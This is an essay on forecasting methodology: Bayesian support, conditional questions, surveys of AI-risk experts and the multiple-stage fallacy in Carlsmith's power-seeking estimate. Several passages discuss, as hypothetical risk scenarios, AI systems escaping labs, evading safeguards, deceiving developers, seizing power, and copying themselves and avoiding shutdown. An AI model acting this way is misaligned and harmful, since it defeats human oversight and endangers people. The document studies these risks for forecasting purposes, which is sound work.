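Mayo argues that evidence supports a claim only if the process that produced it had a good chance of exposing the claim as false. Measuring starlight could never have revealed an error in the part about the water, so it did not test the combined claim. A commenter replied that the measurement had at least ruled out one way the combined claim could be wrong. Mayo answered that a procedure that lets people add whatever they like makes errors more likely instead of ruling them out.

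The participants agree about the probabilities in these examples and disagree mainly about what counts as confirmation or evidence. A reader deciding whether to believe L doesn't need to define either term, but should check L separately, as Schurz does.

### How a shared cause connects early and late claims

Early successes support a later claim when the same underlying fact would make both the early claim (N) and the later claim (L) more likely. Call this fact W, for worldview. For example, W might be that AI can take over most of the work of AI research, N that the length of the tasks AI completes alone will rise sharply, and L that superhuman AI will arrive within five years.

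Suppose, again with invented numbers, that W has a probability of 30%. L is 40% likely if W is true and 2% likely if it is false. Before anything happens, the probability of L is

0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 13.4%

Suppose also that N is 90% likely if W is true and 40% likely if it is false. When N happens, the probability of W rises to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.27 / 0.55 ≈ 49%

and the probability of L rises to

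0.49 × 0.4 + 0.51 × 0.02 ≈ 20.7%

Now suppose that people who reject W had also expected N, giving it an 85% chance. The calculation is otherwise the same, but N now barely affects L.

| Probability of N if W is false | L beforehand | L if N happens | L if N doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 13.4% | 20.7% | 4.5% |
| 85% | 13.4% | 13.9% | 10.4% |

How much an early success supports the later steps depends first on how strongly the rival view predicted the same event, as measured by the ratio of the two probabilities. In the first row, N was 2.25 times as probable under W as under the rival view, an advantage of 1.17 bits. In the second row, the advantage is only 0.08 bits. This advantage is the scoring method's gain over baseline, with the rival view as the baseline.

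If N coming true would have raised the probability of L to 20.7%, N failing has to lower it to 4.5%, as the last column shows. A forecaster who treats early successes as strong support for the later steps therefore can't dismiss early failures as unimportant.

A long list of successes doesn't make up for each one being weak evidence. If five events like the one in the second row all happened, and each was independent of the others under both views, the probability of L would reach only about 16%. Five like the one in the first row would bring it to 39%. It can't go above 40%, because even someone certain of W gives L only a 40% chance. The successes would be weaker evidence if a single new model produced several of them.

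The calculation also assumes that W implied a definite prediction in advance. In Schurz's example, someone explains a recession by saying that God wanted it and that whatever God wants happens. This fits the recession, but the same person could have explained a boom the same way. If someone would have taken fast progress in AI as proof of W, and slow progress as proof that labs were hiding their best models, neither outcome should raise the probability of W.

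### When rivals expect the same progress

Forecasts of AI benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) show how hard it can be to find an event that would favor one view over another. In the AI Digest survey described in the previous section, people who expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030 tended to predict higher scores than people who expected this later. But according to Epoch AI, the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The 2025 results therefore gave neither group much reason to change its mind.

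Some people who expect slow change agree about the scores with people who expect fast change. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize and has argued that such machines are decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmark scores show about progress towards such machines. If Erdil expected scores to rise as fast as Lifland did, rising scores belong in the second row of the table, however impressive they are.

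Revenue growth probably counts against one common kind of scepticism more than test scores do. Sceptics of this kind think models keep becoming more impressive but are much slower to become useful. They would presumably have given a low probability to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI increasing their combined annualized revenue almost fivefold in 2025, as Epoch AI estimates they did. This growth still doesn't show that AI can take over AI research, since customers may pay a great deal for tools that only help people work.

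### When support stops partway

It also matters whether the later step depends on what the early event revealed. Roche and Shogenji explain in *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore* that when one claim supports a second, and the second supports a third, the first doesn't necessarily support the third. For example, learning that someone is an academic philosopher makes it more likely that they have a doctorate, and learning that someone has a doctorate makes it more likely that they are well paid. But learning that someone is an academic philosopher may not make it more likely that they are well paid.

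The support does pass along under a condition called screening off. In the example of N, W and L, this means that once someone knows whether W is true, N has no further bearing on L. The shared-cause calculation relied on this condition. Roche and Shogenji show that a weaker condition is also enough, namely that any other effect N has on L isn't negative.

It could easily be negative in a story about AI risk. Suppose N is a series of alarming but harmless incidents in which AI systems evade their safeguards, L is a serious escape, and W is the claim that AI systems are becoming capable of escaping. The incidents are evidence for W, but they may also frighten labs into better security. The numbers for W and N are the same as in the first row of the table. If W is true, L has a 40% chance if the incidents don't happen and only a 5% chance if they do. If W is false, L has a 2% chance either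 way. Before the incidents, the probability of L is about 4.0%. Afterwards, W has risen from 30% to 49%, but L has fallen to 3.5%. The incidents the forecaster correctly predicted support the forecaster's view of what AI can do, but they also make the predicted disaster less likely.

More often, the early event is unrelated to the later step. A correct forecast of computing power may support a story's assumptions about how quickly companies can build data centres. But if the story ends with an AI deceiving its developers, that step depends on how training shapes an AI's goals, and more data centres reveal little about that. To check how much of the story the early successes support, a reader can ask what someone who knew nothing about the rest of the story would have learned from each one. Choosing informative milestones before the events happen makes this easier, as the next section discusses.

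### Does a good record carry over?

Even when an early event has no direct bearing on L, predicting it correctly may be evidence of the forecaster's skill. Someone who was right when most people were wrong may have better information or judgement, and may be using it for the later claims too. If so, the forecaster's skill is a shared cause of the early successes and the accuracy of the later predictions.

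There is good evidence that forecasting skill is partly general. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) cites earlier research in which superforecasters were accurate across different subjects. Forecasting accuracy also correlates with performance on cognitive tests that don't ask about world events. A forecaster who knows how to use past frequencies and avoid overconfidence can apply those habits to a new subject. If nobody can check L for another decade, a forecaster's record may be some of the only evidence available.

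But the largest study of whether such records carry over to AI and long-term risk is discouraging. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked about both the next few years and the rest of the century. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined the first 38 questions to be settled. Despite their records, the superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts had given it 8.6%. AI did reach that level by then. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts gave 24.6%.

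The superforecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in two climate technologies. Their median forecast for carbon dioxide removed directly from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, about 32 times the actual amount. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50. So even the direction of their errors on AI would have been a poor guide to their errors on climate technology.

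The tournament also compared people's short-term accuracy with their beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. More accurate forecasters didn't systematically favour one side, so a reader can't settle the dispute by siding with them. This doesn't prove that short-term skill is useless for long-term questions, because nobody knows yet which long-term beliefs are right.

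The short-term questions may also have measured the wrong skill. Individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned quantities that move slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster can build a good record on such questions by expecting little to change, but would then tend to miss the rare, large changes in the most dramatic AI stories.

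*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports a similar lack of connection in a survey about computers with subjective experience. Participants who were better at predicting how their peers would answer mostly held the same views as everyone else. Of about 50 correlations, four were statistically significant, and chance would produce two or three. The more accurate participants tended to expect faster growth in the number of digital minds. But predicting peers' opinions is very different from predicting the future, so this gives only slight support to the faster forecasts.

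A method can improve forecasts in general and still harm them on a particular subject. AI forecasters make it possible to test a method on several subjects at once. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), the models' average accuracy score ranged from 49.1 on culture to 63.2 on health, though some of that gap may come from easier health questions. Comparing the same models with and without search is more informative. Access to a news archive and the web improved results in 60 of 72 combinations of model and subject, but every model did worse with it in at least one subject. Kimi K3, for example, lost 4.8 points on geopolitics.

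In the running example, the reader's estimate of the chance of escape depends on whether trust earned on the early claims carries over to the later one. The forecaster gave an AI running a lab's research a 50% chance of escaping, and the outsider gave it 5%. A reader who finds them equally credible would start at 27.5%. Suppose the two easy claims and B (a lab lets AI run its research) all come true. The forecaster gave these events about three times the probability that the outsider did, so the reader should now put about 76% on the forecaster being the better guide to claims like these. The reader's estimate of escape rises to 39% if that trust applies fully to the question of escape, and stays at 27.5% if it doesn't apply at all.

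Here it should probably stay near the lower number. Predicting B requires knowing what companies want and what their models can do, while predicting an escape requires knowing about computer security and how an AI behaves when people stop directing it. The forecaster's record would be more relevant if the forecaster had also correctly predicted that AI systems would get past the safeguards in security tests, when informed outsiders thought they wouldn't.

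## How can conditional questions test steps that have not happened?

In the running example, nobody can observe whether an AI escapes from a lab that lets it run research until a lab does so. But people can say now how likely an escape would be if a lab let an AI run research, and which earlier events would change their minds. Their answers show which news would matter and where people disagree, though they don't settle whether an AI will escape. Anyone can also check whether one person's answers are consistent with each other without waiting for the events.

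### How a conditional question works

A conditional question has a parent, which is the condition, and a child, which is the outcome. In Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs*, the parent is whether Microsoft's search engine Bing would have 5% of the market by March 2024. The child is whether Alphabet, which owns Google, would be worth less than $1 trillion by 2025. Forecasters gave the child a 56% chance if Bing reached 5% and a 44% chance if it didn't. Once the parent's answer is known, Metaculus scores only the matching branch and cancels the other. The child can also be a number or a date. *Metaculus introduces conditional continuous questions* gives the example of forecasting when people will reach Mars, depending on whether SpaceX reaches orbit.

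Prediction markets can do the same with refundable bets. Suppose a trader pays 56 cents for a ticket on Alphabet's decline, refundable if Bing doesn't reach 5%. If Bing does reach 5%, the ticket pays $1 if Alphabet declines and nothing if it doesn't. Buying makes sense only if the trader thinks Alphabet has more than a 56% chance of declining given that Bing reaches 5%, so the price serves as an estimate of P(child|parent).

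### Which milestones are worth asking about?

Suppose an outcome has a probability of 10%, and a milestone with a 30% chance of happening would raise it to 20%. The forecaster can't then choose freely what to believe if the milestone fails. The two branches, weighted by their chances, have to average 10%, so the probability after a failure must be

(0.10 − 0.30 × 0.20) / 0.70 ≈ 5.7%

The forecaster has a 30% chance of raising their forecast by 10 percentage points and a 70% chance of lowering it by 4.3. The expected shift, ignoring direction, is 6 points. The table compares this milestone with one that nearly everyone expects and one that would be alarming but is very unlikely.

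| Chance of milestone | Outcome if it happens | Outcome if it doesn't | Expected shift | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 5.7% | 6.0 points | 6.7% |
| 98% | 10.1% | 5.1% | 0.2 points | 0.1% |
| 1% | 50% | 9.6% | 0.8 points | 1.6% |

The last column is based on value of information, the measure that the Forecasting Research Institute uses to rank questions. It is the improvement in log score on the final outcome that a forecaster expects from learning whether the milestone happened. If the probability of the outcome would move from p to q, the gain is

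q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The value of information is the average of this gain over the two branches, weighted by the probability of each. Dividing it by the expected gain from learning the outcome itself gives the share of uncertainty that the milestone removes. On this measure, the first milestone scores more than 60 times as high as the one that nearly everyone expects.

### Asking experts for milestones

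In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for early signs that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. They interviewed 21 experts, most of them very worried about AI, and three superforecasters. In a typical interview of about an hour, the participant gave a probability of extinction and then suggested events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, often 2030, and would raise that probability a lot. The participant picked the best event, gave a new probability of extinction assuming it had happened, and then repeated the exercise for later dates. Even with the 10% minimum, people tended to propose dramatic, improbable events instead of duller, more likely ones.

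The researchers turned these ideas into 75 questions, replacing vague fears with thresholds. For example, one expert had imagined AI keeping many people from controlling their own lives. The resulting question listed several ways this could happen by 2030, such as AI systems preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and their quick answers helped the researchers choose a shorter list. The superforecasters and 11 worried experts then considered the chosen questions more carefully. On average, the superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.25% and the experts put it at about 17%. The table shows some of the highest-ranked questions and how much of their uncertainty about extinction each answer would remove.

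| Milestone | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response barely reduces the risk | 6.3% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI shuts many people out of voting, their money, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI because it seeks power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
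| By 2070, spending on AI is high, making it safe looks very hard and politicians pay little attention | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| By 2070, no AI is both highly capable and apparently aligned (reliably doing what people intend) | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The exact ranking means little. One superforecaster gave the 2030 lockout a 0.5% chance but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The question removed 25% of that person's uncertainty, compared with an average of about 0.5% for the other seven. The differences between questions were not statistically significant for any pair in either group.

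The comparison with popular questions is stronger evidence that the interviews helped. McCaslin and colleagues also asked the superforecasters about some of the most popular AI questions on forecasting sites. Among questions due by 2030, those from interviews were on average nine times as informative about extinction as the popular ones. Two popular questions, about language models playing chess and AI making films, were barely informative. People may forecast such questions simply because they find them interesting.

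Seven superforecasters also considered every combination of four milestones. If cheap extinction-level pathogens became feasible and AI killed over a million people, their average probability of extinction would rise from 0.94% to 6.2%. The 0.94% was higher than before because two of the seven had roughly quadrupled their estimates since the main survey several months earlier. Most of the individual milestones in the study would have moved the average superforecaster by less than that.

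### Why near-term answers left most of the dispute open

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why thoughtful people disagree so much about AI risk. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. According to its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024), the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31. Participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and searched together for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. Most of these questions would have answers by 2030.

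The dispute was over whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median probability rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to politicians and the public paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4, so the debate didn't cause all of this small convergence.

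One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement between the groups was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap between their forecasts of catastrophe from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by roughly 5%. The median sceptic gave this finding a 1% chance, and would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it occurred. The median worried participant gave it a 25% chance, and would lower their probability of catastrophe from 25% to about 23% if it did not occur. Much of the expected narrowing would therefore come from worried participants lowering their forecasts if no organisation had reached this conclusion by the deadline.

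There is a mathematical reason to expect small numbers here. People can't expect their own estimates to move in a particular direction, because if they did, they should already have changed those estimates. So if two groups agree on how likely a milestone is, learning whether it happened can't reduce the average gap between them. If one outcome would narrow the gap, the other would widen it by at least as much, once each change is weighted by its probability. A milestone can narrow the expected gap only if the groups also disagree about how likely it is.

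For each group, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether people on its own side would change their estimates. The sceptics would learn most from superforecasters raising theirs, and the worried participants from well-known safety researchers halving theirs. This is reasonable if those people would change their minds only for good reasons. But such questions are much less useful for designing a test, because they don't identify the evidence that would persuade those people.

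The groups disagreed less about the distant future. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause at least one of several severe harms, including extinction and a large fall in human well-being, within the next thousand years. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Researchers can learn only a limited amount about that difference from a question that resolves by 2030.

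The essay *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests also using these questions to borrow someone else's breakdown of a problem and fill in one's own probabilities. Two people who do this may still reach different answers, but they can see which step causes the difference.

### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, it asked them about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median probabilities under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030: a slow one in which AI is a capable assistant, and a rapid one in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

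| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

To calculate how much we'd learn from finding out which scenario comes true, we also need a probability for each scenario, which the panel's figures don't provide. An early report said the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance, but the survey had asked what percentage of panellists would eventually choose "rapid" as the best description. Someone could expect 23% of the panel to choose it and still be almost certain that rapid progress won't happen. The institute corrected the wording after readers pointed out the error.

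*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) used a similar rapid scenario. Experts expected the American economy to grow around 4% a year in that scenario, compared with 2.5% when the question didn't specify one. Combined with the catastrophe forecasts, this suggests that 4% growth would be a warning sign. Yet in the 2023 project, learning that growth had averaged at least 4% until 2030 would not have changed the median estimate in either group. The surveys had different respondents, and strong growth can have causes other than AI, but a conditional question could still examine this conflict directly by asking one group for the probability of catastrophe with and without 4% growth.

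### A condition is also a clue

The experts' forecasts for 2100 are five times as high under rapid progress, but worlds with rapid progress probably differ in other ways too. For example, AI may be easier to build in them, so that more groups have it. Slowing AI down therefore wouldn't necessarily remove four-fifths of the risk.

The same panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that AI models turn out to be dangerous, and that governments restrict them 80% of the time if they are dangerous and 10% of the time if they aren't. If models are dangerous, a restriction cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 5%. If they aren't, the chance is 0.1% with or without a restriction.

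Under these assumptions, the probability of catastrophe is 3.4% if governments restrict AI and 0.6% if they don't. Restrictions halve the risk when models are dangerous, but they appear to increase it in the conditional forecasts because governments mostly act when models are dangerous. To learn what the restriction does, a forecaster should compare the risk from dangerous models with a restriction (5%) to the risk from dangerous models without one (10%).

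Conditional questions work well for someone who wants to know how worried to be after hearing that governments have acted, and 3.4% is the right number for that purpose. It is a mistake to use it as advice about whether to act. Metaculus acknowledges that the link between the two events may not be causal when it invites people to pair events that are causally related or that share a common driver.

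People may infer more from a condition than it states. In *Conditional Trees*, learning that no capable, aligned AI existed by 2070 would raise the experts' estimates of extinction by about half, but lower the superforecasters' estimates by about a fifth on average. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the condition as a sign that no very capable AI existed at all.

### Branches that nobody scores

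Metaculus never scores the difference between the two branches of a pair. In the Bing example, the interesting claim is that Bing's success would make Alphabet's decline 12 percentage points more likely. A grader can check the 56% or the 44% against events, but not both. Over many pairs, a grader could check whether forecasters were well calibrated in each kind of branch, but that is little help in scoring a single story about AI.

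The boldest claims are the most likely to go untested, as they are when a grader scores a story step by step. If the sceptics were right that METR had only a 1% chance of finding those dangerous abilities, their forecasts of what would follow had a 99% chance of being cancelled. Similarly, a refundable bet on a condition with a 1% chance of being met will almost certainly return the trader's money without a profit, however good their judgement, so few people have a reason to correct a bad price.

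Long delays make this worse. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast extinction by 2100 together with four of the institute's milestones, and the series closes in July 2100. If extinction occurs, few people, if any, will be left to score the forecasts. Forecasters can still build a track record on the milestones, but as the previous section explained, skill on early questions may not carry over to later ones.

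Asking people again after each milestone would help. The first of the institute's questions are due to resolve by 2030, and McCaslin and colleagues propose checking whether participants then change their estimates of extinction by as much as they said they would. Large differences between the predicted and actual changes would suggest that the original answers poorly reflected what people find convincing. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the expert panel has begun repeating questions, starting with one about AI's effect on society by 2040. That question was not conditional, but repeating the conditional ones would take little extra work.

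### Do the answers fit together?

A person's forecasts can be inconsistent long before any of them turn out wrong. Anyone who gives probabilities for A, for B if A happens, and for both can check them against the multiplication rule for conjunctions. Someone who also answers for the other branch should satisfy

P(B) = P(A) × P(B|A) + P(not A) × P(B|not A)

In the Bing example, the overall probability of Alphabet's decline must therefore lie between 44% and 56%. A person who gives 30% has made a mistake somewhere, whatever happens to either company.

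Even superforecasters in the conditional trees study often began by rating extinction and a milestone together as more likely than extinction alone, which is the conjunction fallacy. For example, someone might give extinction a 0.1% chance, a milestone a 20% chance, and extinction a 1% chance if the milestone happened. The last two numbers imply at least a 0.2% chance of extinction. The survey software flagged answers like these and prompted people to revise them.

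A bookmaker who gave inconsistent probabilities would lose money. In the running example, suppose one gives a 20% chance that a lab lets AI run its research (B), a 50% chance that the AI then escapes (C), and only a 4% chance of both. The consistent figure for both is 10%. A trader can make three bets with this bookmaker:

1. Buy a ticket for 4 cents that pays $1 if B and C both happen.
2. Sell a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if C happens, with a refund if B doesn't.
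3. Sell a ticket for 10 cents that pays 50 cents if B happens.

The trader makes 6 cents in every case. If B doesn't happen, for instance, the trader takes in 60 cents, pays out 4 and refunds 50. The guaranteed profit is a natural measure of how inconsistent the forecasts are.

Paleka and colleagues (2024) built on this idea in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. Their software generates sets of logically related questions, puts them to a language model and measures how much a trader could earn from contradictions in the answers. For example, a trader could profit from a model that gave both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election. More consistent models also tended to have better Brier scores on questions with known answers. The checks are therefore a useful early warning for forecasts about 2050 or 2100, though a correlation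 found on questions that resolved quickly may not hold for distant ones.

Passing the checks doesn't make a forecast right. The forecaster and the informed outsider in the running example would both pass, although they disagree widely about B and C. A model that sees all the questions at once can also pass just by multiplying its other answers, so it is better to ask each question in a separate session.

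If language models were accurate enough, they could answer far more conditional questions than any panel of experts has time for. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* reported in 2024 that the combined forecasts of several models rivalled those of a human crowd. But according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, bots scored below professional forecasters in Metaculus's tournaments in four consecutive quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, by 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points. All but the second gap were statistically significant. Professionals were still ahead of individual bots on a 2026 leaderboard cited in the same source.

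*AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on claims that models have matched superforecasters when the evidence comes from questions that had already resolved, because information about the answers can leak into the test. Consistency checks avoid this problem because they work on questions that nobody can answer yet.

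## When does multiplying the steps of an argument mislead?

A chain of probabilities can pass every consistency check and still give a badly wrong answer. The multiplication rule is a theorem, so the error must come from the probabilities being multiplied or from other routes to the same outcome that the chain leaves out. Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. It makes an event look improbable by splitting it into many stages and multiplying probabilities that are too low. Two well-known estimates about AI have faced this criticism, one from a researcher who is worried about AI and the other from two forecasters who doubt that it will transform the economy soon.

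### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently take power away from humanity by 2070. It considers systems that are better than the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from having power over people. The table refers to them as "strategic agents." Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

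| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build strategic agents | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Agents that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that will, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some agents in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
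| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, drastically reducing how good the future can be | 95% | 5.1% |

Steps 3 to 5 together cut the final probability by a factor of almost ten, while the other three halve it. Carlsmith gave step 3 40% partly because he expected ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems before use. He doubted step 4 largely because smaller failures, or "warning shots", would push companies and governments to act. At step 5, he thought humanity might still recover control because even $1 trillion of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

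In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without saying which steps had changed. Small increases would have been enough, since raising the two 65% figures to 75%, the 80% to 92% and the two 40% figures to 46% gives 10.4%. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

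Most of the steps can't be graded yet, but the first two now look much more likely than they did in 2021. For step 1, Lifland and colleagues think AI may well be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, more than four decades ahead of Carlsmith's deadline. Carlsmith's main doubt about step 2 was that companies might not need AI that plans, but they now sell AI agents that plan. No AI has caused anything close to $1 trillion of damage by seeking power.

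If we treat steps 1 and 2 as certain and keep the other estimates the same, the total rises to 9.9%, nearly double the original figure. It rises even though we have no new evidence about whether AI systems seek power or whether people could stop them.

### Ten steps to transformative AI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* for an essay contest whose judges put the probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. The contest set a high bar for AGI, requiring AI that can do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean systems already in large-scale use for under $25 an hour. As in Carlsmith's chain, each probability in their argument is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

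| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| Someone finds a way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
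| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The cost step lowers the total most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the human brain, and they expected hardware to improve at most about 100-fold within 15 years. An AGI that needed as much computation as a brain would still be about 1,000 times too expensive. But it might need far less computation, or far more. After combining this uncertainty with their uncertainty about hardware, they gave the step a probability of 16%.

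None of the ten steps has reached its deadline. Nothing has derailed AI since 2023, but that is weak evidence about the next 16 years. If the risk from the five dangers at the end of the list were spread evenly over the period, getting through the first three and a half years would raise the chance of avoiding all of them from 38% to 45%, and the overall probability only from 0.4% to just under 0.5%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the risks of war and regulation to grow as AGI approached, which makes the lack of disruption so far even weaker evidence.

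Their predictions about software have held up less well. METR's estimate that AI has substantially sped up Anthropic's progress fits poorly with their pessimism about AI accelerating its own development, although they were thinking mainly of chips. Better algorithms could also reduce the computation that an AGI needs. But setting the probability of both software steps to 100% raises the total only to 1.7%, and doing the same for the cost step as well raises it to about 10%. Automating white-collar work alone wouldn't satisfy their definition, which also requires robots.

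They admitted that a framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". For the product to reach 10%, the ten probabilities would need to average about 79%. They argued that their chain was still fair because its steps were general enough to cover many designs and each probability really was conditional on the earlier steps. For example, they assumed that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's.

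### Silver's six stages

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to survive, from the early free-for-all through the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire to the party's convention, and gave him about a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six halves gives 1.6%. By March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74%. Yudkowsky made this his main example of the multiple-stage fallacy.

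His first objection is that Silver's later probabilities probably weren't conditional on the earlier successes. Suppose a forecaster in 2015 thought Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, with an 80% chance at every stage, or a weak one, with a 20% chance. Asked about any one stage without knowing the other results, this forecaster would say 50%. But weak candidates usually fail early, so a candidate who passes the first stage is probably strong, and the chance at the second stage is

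0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

Trump's chances at the remaining four stages are about 76%, 79%, 80% and 80%. Multiplying all six chances gives him a 13% chance of the nomination, about eight times the result of multiplying six 50% chances. If he passed the first four stages, he would have a 64% chance of passing the last two.

Early success can also make later success easier. Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* points out that by January 2016 Trump had lasted long enough for the party's rules to favour him. Yudkowsky adds that people rarely adjust their estimates of later success far enough when they only imagine the early success. Seeing Trump win several states changes a forecaster's view of the race more than imagining those wins does.

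The 74% is an imperfect check on Silver's forecast, because traders in the markets had seen how Trump won, not just that he had passed four stages. One upset also can't prove that the method is bad. A forecaster who had correctly worked out 13% would have been surprised too, though with a log-score penalty of about 2.9 bits instead of 5.6. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes Silver later saying that he and his colleagues "basically got the Republican race wrong".

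Yudkowsky also objects that people avoid assigning high probabilities. The markets' 74% implied something like a 90% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and an 80% chance that he would then win at the convention. Those figures might have sounded overconfident to someone who had read about overconfidence, but multiplying cautious estimates for every stage gives an extremely low probability for the whole.

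| Chance of success at each of six steps | All six succeed | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| 80% | 26.2% | 73.8% |
| 90% | 53.1% | 46.9% |

For the same reason, a writer can lower the total by adding steps that the earlier ones already imply. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) reorganises Carlsmith's argument and includes the precondition that some AI systems know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Adding this step to Carlsmith's chain at 80% would reduce his total from 5.1% to 4.1%. But an agent that understands how to gain power over people very probably knows what it is, so given the other steps, this one should have a probability close to 100% and barely change the total.

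Yudkowsky's remaining objection is that people forget that an outcome can come about by other routes, without every listed stage happening. He didn't think this mattered much in Silver's case. He concluded that nobody should use this style of reasoning at all, which goes further than his objections support.

### Kaufman's defence

Yudkowsky most harshly criticised Jeff Kaufman, who had estimated the chance that cryonics would work. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that his probabilities were conditional, as he had explained in a footnote. For example, his probability that his cryonics organisation would go out of business assumed that society hadn't already collapsed. He also thought that simulating a revived person was unlikely to be too expensive, because a world that had got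 that far would probably have very cheap computers.

Kaufman had left out alternative routes because he thought they were negligible. He gave less than a 0.1% chance to reviving the frozen body itself, rather than scanning the brain and simulating it. He also denied choosing his steps to get a low answer. He had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up, and would have signed up if the model's estimate had reached it. But he accepted that his first version had given too much weight to unspecified problems, since its "other" categories added up to a 75% chance of failure.

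The footnote may not have been enough. One commenter calculated that Kaufman gave only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become popular and successful, which would also make it more likely that someone developed revival technology. Kaufman's model had around 30 probabilities, and adjusting each one for a surprise like that is very hard. Kaufman agreed that this was a real weakness of the method.

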